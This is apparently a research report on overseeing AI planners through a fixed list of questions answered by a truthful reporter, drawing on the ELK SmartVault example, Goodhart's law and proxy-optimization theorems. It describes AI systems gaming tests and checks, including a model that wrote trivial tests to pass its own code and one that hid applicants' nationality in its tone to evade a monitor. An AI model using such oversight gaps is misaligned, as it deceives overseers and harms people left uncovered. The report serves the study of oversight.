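# Optimizing AI plans against a fixed set of overseer questions

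## The set-up: a planner, a truthful reporter and a list of questions

An AI system that searches through a great many possible plans may choose one that no person can understand. One proposal for keeping control of such a system is to ask about a plan's consequences instead of examining how it works. A *planner* searches through possible plans and proposes the one that scores best. An *overseer*, who may be one person or a committee, decides whether to allow it. The overseer first puts a list of questions to a *reporter*, a system that answers questions about what the plan would lead to. For example, the overseer might ask whether the money will still be in the account or whether the hospital will still have power. The plan passes if every answer is acceptable. The question list is *fixed* if it stays the same for every plan and over time.

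Most research on this arrangement has focused on the reporter, because an answer is of little use if it may be false. That research also produced the standard example, which comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report facts that it has worked out but that do not show in its output. They posed the problem with an example about a diamond.

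### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that in the right combination can stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. At the core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The *planner* is a search procedure that looks for action sequences whose predicted footage scores well. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining it as a brute-force search.

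The search ranks plans by their footage, so it gives a good score to a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but also to one that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake or one that tampers with the camera. The owner could install more cameras and set them to watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because it may fail once the plans become sophisticated enough. They also see something dangerous and unstable in having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

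They rely instead on information the predictor must already contain. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a fake has replaced the real one, its calculations must include the swap. So the overseer should be able to ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the overseer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

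### What it takes for the answer to be true

The reporter in this design is an extra output attached to the predictor, sharing the part of the computation that works out what is going on. It should translate the predictor's representation of the world into the owner's. The predictor might record what lies at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". An honest reporter searches the points for the diamond and gives its location in the owner's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

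Training could also produce what ARC calls the human simulator. This reporter works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and action sequence, and gives that conclusion as its answer. If the footage is convincingly faked to hide a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. People can grade answers reliably only in situations they understand, where the two reporters give identical answers, so training on grades alone does not favor either one. When it announced the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

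An honest reporter is a strong assumption. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. They also distinguish honesty (saying what one believes) from truthfulness (saying what is true), and show that the two coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information.

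Experiments are not much more encouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get truthful judgments from language models without giving the methods reliable human labels to learn from. They tested both prompting methods and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, and no method did reliably well on all three of the difficulties they studied. On a set of political claims, most methods picked out a statement's political leaning when the prompt had asked for something else. The study used fairly small models and did not test every known method, so it does not prove that an honest reporter is impossible, but it does show that we should not assume we can get one.

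From here on, this report assumes that the reporter translates faithfully and the predictor is right about what each plan leads to, so every answer the overseer hears is true. This is far beyond what anyone can currently build, but assuming it rules out false answers, so anything that still goes wrong must come from the questions.

### Narrow questions

Some questions have no true answer, because the person asking has no clear idea what they mean in the case at hand. Christiano and colleagues therefore confine themselves to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the human, in cases where anyone who understood what was happening would find the right answer unambiguous. "Is this the chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" is a narrow question. A physicist may see the chair only as fields in constant flux, but if somebody has since swapped it for a lookalike, "nothing has happened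 to it" is plainly false. "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is far outside the narrow range, so the overseer can't ask it, even though a true answer would make the other questions on the list unnecessary.

The restriction has a drawback, which "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" openly accepts. Important things may happen that people cannot understand and have no way to ask about. In one of the paper's examples, tiny machines fill a man's brain, and when a friend asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines push him toward 7. If the reporter is asked why he said 7, it may answer that it was chance, because humans never had a better explanation for such things and the reporter does not have to teach them new concepts. But if the machines had supplied his answer to "What is the capital of France?", the reporter would be unambiguously wrong to say that he answered from what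 he learned at school.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because they see securing a good future as something like keeping the diamond safe. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. In a world that is going well, it should also be clear whether people are safe, so if it is unclear whether someone is alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

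They sketch how this could guide a decision. A person cannot judge the far future but can judge the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock a door, and the person will miss a meal if it stays open. The person compares the two versions of tomorrow and would rather hand decisions to the self who has eaten. That later self chooses whom to trust next, and so on along a chain of delegates, each hopefully somewhat wiser than the last. The AI then picks the action that it predicts the final delegate would like. No one in the chain needs answers to anything beyond mundane questions about the recent past and the near future.

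Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a lot has to hold for this to work. Keeping people safe must be fairly easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans for them, and small errors of judgment at each link could lead the whole chain astray. On the second problem, they fairly reply that people growing up without AI run the same risk. They deal separately with subtle manipulation of the people in the chain.

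For an overseer with a fixed list, though, the weak point is that the argument describes the kind of question needed but does not supply the list. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the overseer has to distinguish the ordinary explanation for footage of safe and happy people from all the strange explanations that would produce the same footage. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture. The people may be actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. The paper ends these examples with "and so on", but a fixed list of questions cannot be left open-ended.

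The missing questions can be ordinary. Suppose the planner favors plans that save money, and the cheapest way to defeat thieves is to fill the vault with nitrogen every night. The reporter truthfully answers that the diamond is still on the pedestal and that the camera shows what is really in the room. One morning a cleaner comes in early and suffocates. The reporter would also have truthfully answered the narrow question "Will anyone die in the vault?", but it was not on the list. The death is an *uncovered harm*, a harm that changes no answer on the question list.

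### A filter or a target

How much an uncovered harm matters depends on what the overseer does with the answers. The *payoff* $u(p)$ of a plan $p$ is the quantity the planner maximizes, such as money saved. The set $A$ of *passing plans* contains every plan for which the true answer to each question on the list is acceptable.

The overseer can use the list as a filter on finished work. The planner picks the plan with the highest payoff, paying no attention to the questions, and the overseer then asks them. If an answer is bad, the plan is dead and the matter ends there. Alternatively the answers can be part of what the planner aims at, in which case it looks directly for

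$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in A} u(p),$$

the best-paying plan that passes.

A strict filter protects the overseer only because the overseer is willing to end up with no plan. If the overseer instead responds to each rejection by asking for the next best plan, with no limit on retries, the planner goes down its plans in order of payoff and stops at the first member of $A$, which is $p^{*}$. This is exactly the plan that a search against the list would find, even if the planner never sees any of the questions.

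Training takes this further if the answers feed into a reward, because each round makes the planner more likely to produce plans with good answers, and the change affects every plan it makes afterward. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of optimization in mind from the start. They wanted a reward signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximize, and noted that it could be used either for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, or as the objective of a search. ARC hoped to train systems on how much people like the actions they propose, with the reporter telling people what they need to know to judge those actions.

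*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design, which uses a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions as a guardrail. Before the system releases an output, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the probability of some harmful event compared with releasing nothing. If the estimate is at or above a set threshold, the system withholds the output. "Honest" is a weaker requirement here than in the SmartVault, because it allows for error.

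The designers choose the harmful event in advance, so the guardrail is something like a list with one question. Bengio and colleagues write that specifying the harm so that it withstands optimization pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem." Their main theorem does not need a perfect specification, because it concerns the separate risk that training might produce a predictor that hides the specified harm. They also note that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could in principle add up to a larger effect, so passing the check every time does not show that the whole course of action is safe.

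### Goodhart's law

An older name for the worry about optimization pressure is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after monetary measures broke down when central banks adopted them as targets. Strathern wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

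A measure of this kind is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes what happens when language models are trained to score well on a proxy. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward unusual outputs that are barely represented in the data used to build the proxy, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

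Goodhart's law holds more strongly in some cases than in others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimization always makes things worse. It advises validating a proxy under the *selection pressure* it will face, meaning a search that favors high-scoring plans as strongly as the real one will, because a correlation observed under weaker selection is only limited evidence.

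Passing the question list is a proxy for being a plan the overseer would want. It may be a very good proxy among plans that nobody has optimized, since most ways of guarding a diamond do not harm the cleaner. It is slightly unusual because the planner only has to satisfy it, whereas in the textbook case the planner maximizes the proxy itself. Here the planner maximizes a separate payoff, which may reward the very things the list leaves out.

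Christiano and colleagues name Goodhart's law among the problems they set aside in their work on honest reporting. So even if that work succeeded completely, it would leave open what happens when every answer is true but the list of questions is incomplete.

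## How search selects harms that no question covers

### A million plans for one factory

A factory owner wants to cut costs, and the planner has 1,000,000 possible plans to search. Of these, 900,000 are harmless. The other 100,000 each carry one of ten harms, such as poisoning the river or weakening the roof, with 10,000 plans for each harm. The overseer has eight questions, each of which catches a different harm. The reporter answers truthfully, so the overseer rejects 80,000 harmful plans. Of the 920,000 plans that pass, 20,000 carry one of the two harms that no question covers.

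Picking a plan at random without asking any questions gives a harmful one 10% of the time. Picking at random from only the plans that pass lowers this to about 2.2% (20,000 of 920,000), so filtering alone works fairly well even with an incomplete list of questions.

A planner, however, picks the plan with the highest payoff. Suppose the payoffs of harmless plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful plans have the same distribution but with mean 1. A higher mean for harmful plans is plausible in cost-cutting, since not treating the waste water saves money. The advantage is modest, as a random harmful plan still has a lower payoff than a random harmless one about a quarter of the time.

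How suspicious should the overseer be of a passing plan with payoff $t$? The passing plans contain 20,000 harmful ones to 900,000 harmless ones, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 45. Then multiply by how much more common a payoff of $t$ is among harmful plans:

$$\text{odds}(t)=\frac{20{,}000}{900{,}000}\cdot\frac{e^{-(t-1)^2/2}}{e^{-t^2/2}}=\frac{1}{45}\,e^{\,t-0.5}.$$

Each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds that a passing plan is harmful by about 2.7. The odds are even at a payoff of 4.3, and above that the plan is probably harmful.

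The more plans the planner compares, the higher the payoff of the best one, and the worse these odds become:

| Passing plans compared | Typical payoff of the best | Odds of harm at that payoff | Chance that the best is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 920,000 (all) | 5.1 | 2.1 | 68% |

The last column averages over every payoff the best plan might turn out to have. If $F(t)$ is the chance that a passing plan pays at most $t$, the best of $n$ plans pays at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^n$, and

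$$P_n=\int \frac{\text{odds}(t)}{1+\text{odds}(t)}\;d\big[F(t)^n\big].$$

Every plan in the table passes all eight questions, and every answer is true. The overseer sees the same perfect record whether the planner has compared one plan or 920,000, but the risk rises from 2.2% with one plan to over two-thirds with 920,000.

With no questions, the best of the full million plans is harmful about 93.5% of the time. If the overseer applies a strict filter to that plan and allows no retries, it rejects the plan about 75% of the time, because four-fifths of the harms are on the list, and the factory then gets nothing. About 19% of the time an uncovered harm goes through, and about 6.5% of the time the plan is harmless. Allowing retries gets the owner a plan every time, but it raises the chance that an uncovered harm goes through from 19% to 68%.

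If harmful plans have no higher payoffs than harmless ones, the exponential factor disappears. The odds of harm are then 1 to 45 at every payoff, so the probability stays at 2.2% however hard the planner searches.

### What the effect depends on

For the search to select a harm that no question covers, such a harm must exist, it must go with higher payoff, and the search must be strong enough to find it.

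The existence of uncovered harms is the easiest of these to underestimate. In the factory, nine questions leave only one harm in ten uncovered, yet the best passing plan is harmful about 50% of the time. A tenth question would bring that risk to zero. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to expect gaps when an AI system has many tools. Tools can fail individually or when two of them interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these possible failures it covers tends to zero.

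This argument is weaker against questions about consequences than against checks on how a system works. "Will anyone die?" covers a death caused by any pair of tools, including pairs the overseer has never heard of. The overseer needs enough questions to cover the kinds of harm. There are presumably far fewer of these than ways to cause them, but nobody has a complete list of either.

The effect of search depends on whether harmful plans tend to have higher or lower payoffs than harmless ones. If their mean payoff were one unit lower, the odds of harm would be $\frac{1}{45}e^{-t-0.5}$, or about 1 in 11,000 at a payoff of 5, and searching harder would make the choice safer. But comparing averages can mislead, because search selects from the top of the range. If harmful plans had the same mean payoff as harmless ones but a standard deviation of 1.5, the odds of harm at a payoff of 5 would be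 about 15 to 1, because almost no harmless plans reach that payoff.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, simulated a more extreme case. They studied a common way of running language models: sample $N$ outputs, drop those a safety filter rejects, and return the one a reward model scores highest. In their toy problem, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe outputs are worth much less on average (0.2 against 0.8), but their scores contain five times as much random error. The share of returned outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with a single candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

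Their filter makes mistakes, while the overseer's list is missing questions, but selection works the same way in both cases. A few bad options pass and are then compared with the others on score.

The factory's percentages may not hold for a real system, because the risk also depends on the exact shape of the payoff distribution. Suppose harmless payoffs follow an exponential distribution, which thins out more slowly than a normal one, and harmful plans get the same one-unit bonus. Above a payoff of 1, the bonus multiplies the odds that a plan is harmful by a constant $e$, so those odds never exceed $e/45$. The risk levels off at 5.7% no matter how many plans the planner compares.

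El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law also depends on a tail, that of the gap between the measure and the goal. They assumed that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When the goal and the gap are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the measure gradually stops correlating with the goal, but raising the measure still raises the expected goal without limit. They call this benign. In one of their examples with a heavy-tailed gap, the expected goal instead falls toward its minimum. Few overseers will know which case they are in, because that depends on rare plans that hardly appear in a sample of ordinary ones.

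Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on how strong a search must be to select an unsafe output in their setting. In the simplest case, 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, so the chance that the best of $N$ samples is unsafe is at least $1-0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. They also construct cases in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs are unsafe but pass, and roughly $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to find one with high probability. In such cases, a filter that passes a tenth as many unsafe outputs only makes the search take about ten times longer.

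The effect was milder in their experiment with real language models. They took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and sampled 256 responses to each from a small open model. One model filtered the responses for safety, another ranked them by quality, and a separate classifier decided which were actually unsafe. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. When the researchers changed only the ranking model, the share fell to 6.8%.

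In a small part of these cases, 1.6% of the time with either ranking model, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so the ranking model had no safe response to choose. The difference came from cases in which an unsafe response beat a safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with the original ranking model and 5.3% with the replacement. The experiment therefore supports the condition about payoff fairly directly, because the same filter with the same errors became more or less dangerous depending on what the search rewarded.

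Both the bounds and the factory example assume that the planner draws plans independently and then chooses among them. A planner that uses earlier scores to decide where to look next could find the bad plans faster. Wachi and colleagues mention this possibility but do not prove or measure it.

### A model in which harm frees up resources

In the factory example, the link between harm and payoff is an assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives it from scarcity. The paper's model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum $b_i$ that it can't fall below.

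The person gives a robot a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and rises strictly with each of those. The robot changes the world step by step through feasible states, and the proxy eventually gets as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The robot may use any method to do this.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some $s^*$, then every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum, $s^*_k=b_k$.

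The proof is a trade. Suppose an unmentioned attribute $k$ ended above its minimum. Take a small amount $\varepsilon$ away from it. Since $C$ is strictly increasing, this leaves some slack in the constraint, and since $C$ is continuous, some $\delta>0$ of a mentioned attribute $j$ fits into that slack. With $\mathbf e_i$ standing for one unit of attribute $i$, the new state is

$$s'=s^*-\varepsilon\,\mathbf e_k+\delta\,\mathbf e_j .$$

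It is feasible, and its proxy score is higher because the proxy rises with $s_j$ and doesn't depend on $s_k$. So $s^*$ did not have the highest feasible proxy score, and a thorough robot would not have settled there. This happens even if the robot has no hostility toward attribute $k$, as long as $k$ takes up something the robot can use elsewhere.

The theorem alone doesn't establish serious harm, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the potential harm with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

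Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, with zero as the lowest possible value. Utility is then 16. The robot raises revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy, by equal amounts and lowers the other two equally. Utility rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the robot continues. When the attributes reach 7, 7, 1 and 1, utility is back to 16. The robot stops at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the proxy reaches its maximum of about 14.1. Utility is also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

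The loss here is limited, because neglected attributes can only fall to zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited losses. It considers the states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ to the person:

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}.$$

By the theorem, this set is compact (here, closed and bounded) for every $u$ if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy can lower utility as far as you like. Loosely, compactness means that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad. The condition on proxies is that for any utility level $u$, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that if $b_k<B$, fully optimizing the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or lower.

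Among the states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. If attribute $k$ can still fall in that state, giving up a little more of it, as in the trade above, raises the proxy score further. No state worth at least $u$ has a score that high, so a robot that optimizes the proxy thoroughly must end up in a state worth less than $u$.

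These losses can be much larger than the gains. Suppose the four attributes and the proxy stay the same, but the constraint is $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 4$, and every attribute starts at 0 and has a minimum of $-10$. The robot can raise the proxy from 0 to about 1.39 by lowering the two unmentioned attributes to $-10$, but utility falls from 0 to about $-18.6$. The last few units of reduction free up almost no room under the constraint, but the robot makes them anyway because the proxy doesn't include those two attributes.

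### Replacing the proxy with vetoes

It isn't obvious that the theorems apply to a planner, because the robot always gains from more of a mentioned attribute, while a planner only has to satisfy the overseer's questions.

Theorem 1 carries over with a small change. Suppose the payoff is one attribute, such as revenue, and each question requires some covered attribute to be at least $\tau_i$. If an uncovered attribute is above its minimum, the planner can trade a little of it for revenue without changing any covered attribute, so all the answers stay the same and the plan still passes. The uncovered attributes therefore fall to their minimum, as before. The covered attributes fall to exactly their thresholds, because the planner can also trade anything above $\tau_i$ for revenue.

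With the recommender's numbers, a planner that maximizes revenue without any questions reaches a revenue of 10 and leaves everything else at 0, for a utility of 10. Adding two questions that require engagement and diversity to be at least 5 lowers revenue to 7.07 and raises engagement and diversity to 5 each, but well-being stays at 0. Utility is then 17.1, and a third question, about well-being, raises it to the ideal 20. With the exponential constraint and thresholds of zero, two questions raise utility from about $-28.6$ to $-9.3$. The two questions improve utility substantially in both cases, but they don't limit how low the attribute they miss can go.

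Other assumptions fit vetoes less well. The proof assumes that attributes can be reduced by arbitrarily small amounts, but many harms, such as a bridge collapse, are all or nothing. A planner then chooses the uncovered harm only if it frees more resources than the best harmless alternative, and it may not. The assumption that every attribute uses up a shared resource can also fail. If the vault has a cheap lock that works as well as nitrogen, leaving the cleaner alive takes no extra resources.

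In the model, the robot can also change one attribute without changing the others, but real harms are often linked. A plan that poisons the river may kill fish, make bathers ill and bring in an inspector, so an overseer who asked about any of these would catch it. The coverage of a list of questions therefore depends on these links as well as on its length. This is the most hopeful point for the overseer, although strong search tends to find the unusual plans in which a harm occurs without its usual effects.

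Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one way to avoid listing everything. If the robot kept all unmentioned attributes at their starting values, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. An overseer could not easily get the same effect by asking "Does anything else change?", because the true answer is yes for nearly every plan worth carrying out. Asking only about changes that matter requires knowing which ones do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can do better, but then the list is no longer fixed.

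Wang and Huang drop another strong assumption, that optimization is thorough. Their agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent gives the evaluation a weight of $\lambda$ and the principal's true goals a weight of $1-\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions.

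The shortfall can be moderate. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them and values it correctly, and $\lambda=0.5$. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated dimension and 20% on the other, instead of half on each, and total quality falls by about 5%. A catastrophic shortfall requires near-complete optimization and an unevaluated dimension that can get very bad. As Wang and Huang acknowledge, the basic result is an old one from economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

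Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Their bound has the form

$$\text{bits needed}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D .$$

Here $p$ is the largest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. $D$ measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. If the required value is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would achieve 0.001, the formula gives a $D$ of 4 bits. If the agent also has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any particular outcome, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits.

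Under the paper's conditions, random behavior is safe. An untrained robot falls over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. The factory's random passing plan differs from its best one in the same way. The paper also proves that limited optimization can be better than either random behavior or full optimization.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This is its weak point when applied to a question list, because one short question in ordinary language sorts an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems doubtful for a group as broad as "everyone survives", which a capable agent could nearly always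 reach. If safe outcomes come in a few large, easily reachable groups, the bound becomes very small. So the theorem is strong evidence against specifying a good world outcome by outcome, but much weaker evidence against asking whether anybody dies.

### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that selecting on a measure can go wrong. They imagine a regulator who permits every state in which the measure reaches some threshold, which is close to what an overseer does with a list of questions.

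*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing high values of the measure also chooses high values of the error. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a group is usually not the best player. In the factory, the owner's real gain is the payoff minus any losses from harm. Selecting on payoff favors both real savings and savings that come from doing damage, so the effect has the same form.

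A filter with noisy measurements can produce this kind of error before any search begins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a single proposed change to an AI system. The change's true harm is $e$, and the test has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $e$. The test is right on average, but the change is accepted only if the error is large enough to make it look beneficial, and in those cases the error averages about $1.53e$. The truthful reporter removes this problem for harms on the list, leaving only the harms that no question covers.

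*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. The standard example, from Garrabrant's original post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Taller people are usually better at basketball, but Wadlow, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. In the factory, 97.8% of ordinary passing plans are harmless, but most passing plans with a payoff above 4.3 are harmful.

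These two variants call for different responses. If the only problem is regressional, Garrabrant advises still taking the option with the highest score, because it remains the best bet even though its score is too high. That advice fails in the factory if the harms are serious. Suppose each harm cancels out 10 units of payoff. The expected net value of a passing plan then rises to 1.1 at a payoff of about 2.2 before starting to fall, and is about $-1.7$ at a payoff of 5. So the factory is partly an extremal case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because it involves extrapolating beyond familiar territory rather than interpolating within it.

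*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the measure without changing the goal, such as a teacher altering grades. Garrabrant's test for it is whether the problem disappears when you only sample cases with a high score instead of acting to raise the score. The factory's planner only chooses from existing plans, so causal Goodhart does not occur there. It arises when a planner edits a plan to improve an answer, for instance by canceling the inspections when the question is whether inspectors will find a violation.

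*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. A brute-force search is not such an agent, and the factory example doesn't need one, but a complicated search might contain one. Garrabrant imagines searching for a plan to reach Mars, where adversaries inside the search propose building a superintelligence that gets you there and also kills you. This plan would pass if the overseer's questions covered only reaching Mars.

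*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that "regressional" does not feel like something the original law was about. Both objections are fair, but it is still useful for the overseer to know that ordinary selection among existing plans is enough to favor harms that no question covers, even without an adversary or tampering.

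### Do the questions make things worse?

In the factory example, the list of questions reduces risk, even though it seems to steer the planner toward harms the overseer forgot to ask about. The questions lower the risk from 10% to 2.2% for a random plan and from 93.5% to 68% for the best plan. They remove about 78% of the random plan's risk but only about 27% of the best plan's, so testing them on a random sample of plans would greatly overstate how much they help with the best one. Overseers should still use the questions, because they lower the best plan's risk by 25.5 percentage points.

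The risk did not rise because adding a question that rejects only harmful plans can't turn a harmless choice into a harmful one. If the planner's best plan is harmless, it passes the new question and remains the best. If the best plan is harmful, the question either leaves it in place or makes the planner choose another, which may be harmless.

The argument fails when a question also rejects harmless plans. An overseer who vetoes any plan that uses chemicals might reject a safe plan with the highest payoff, and the next best plan might be the one that weakens the roof. The argument can also fail when some harms are worse than others. If the best plan makes a bad smell and the next best collapses the building, a question about smells leads to a worse outcome. An overseer with a short list of questions should therefore cover the most serious harms first and avoid rejecting plans unnecessarily.

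A list can also do harm by making an overseer overconfident. Suppose an overseer will accept a 5% risk. Without a list, the overseer would refuse to go ahead, because even a random plan is harmful 10% of the time. With the list, the overseer might investigate a random sample of passing plans in depth, find that about 2.2% are harmful, and approve the planner's choice. The 2.2% figure is accurate for a random passing plan, but the planner's choice is the best of 920,000, and its risk is 68%.

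## How a true answer can leave a harm out

### Missing subjects and convenient limits

The simplest gap is a subject that no question covers, like the cleaner's safety in the vault. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a programming task with such a gap. The model first wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

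As in the factory, the missing question caused this only because exploiting the gap was rewarded. The researchers also trained a model with the same grades but rewarded each step only for its own grade, so easy tests brought no benefit later. That model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the good tests.

A question can also cover the right subject but too short a period. Suppose a company has to bury toxic waste, and the overseer asks, "Will the barrels leak within ten years?" Barrels that last longer cost more, and those on sale have lifetimes spread evenly from zero to 50 years. A passing barrel chosen at random would last 30 years on average, but the planner chooses the cheapest one, which leaks soon after the tenth year. Limits on place and amount have the same effect. If the overseer asks only about wells inside the town, the cheapest site may be just outside the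 boundary. If the rule allows ten milligrams of solvent per liter of waste water, the plan will release almost ten.

This is the trade from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which anything above a threshold is worth giving up for more payoff. A limit is therefore safe only if the overseer could accept a plan that only just meets it.

### Harms spread over several plans

An overseer who vets plans one at a time can approve every part of a harm. Suppose a town receives proposals for ten factories, each taking 5% of the river's water. The overseer asks whether each one will take more than 10%. All ten pass, but together they take half the river's water, and the fish die.

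A better question would be "Will the river still have enough water for the fish?" If the factories came up for review one at a time, the true answer would change to "no" at the first factory that left too little water, and the overseer could stop there. The question doesn't help if all ten come up at once and the reporter assesses each as though the other nine won't go ahead. The "no" may also come too late if the earlier plans have done something irreversible.

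A planner that gains from the combination has a reason to look for it. Farquhar and colleagues built a loan task in which a model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any discussion of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers created the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

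With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet changing the nationality on an application still changed its decisions. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite of the application, and the decision relied only on that rewrite. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model described a Welsh woman's finances as sound and questioned the same figures for an English woman, without mentioning nationality in either rewrite. When the researchers rewarded each step separately, nationality no longer affected the decisions.

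### Words in strange situations

Suppose a planner designs robotic surgery for a pet dog, and the overseer asks whether the dog will be healthy afterward. One plan rebuilds the dog as its own mirror image. Every organ works perfectly, so the answer is yes. But the molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and the mirrored dog starves because it can't live on any food found on Earth. The example comes from the discussion under *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, a technical post about how far a system can extend human concepts.

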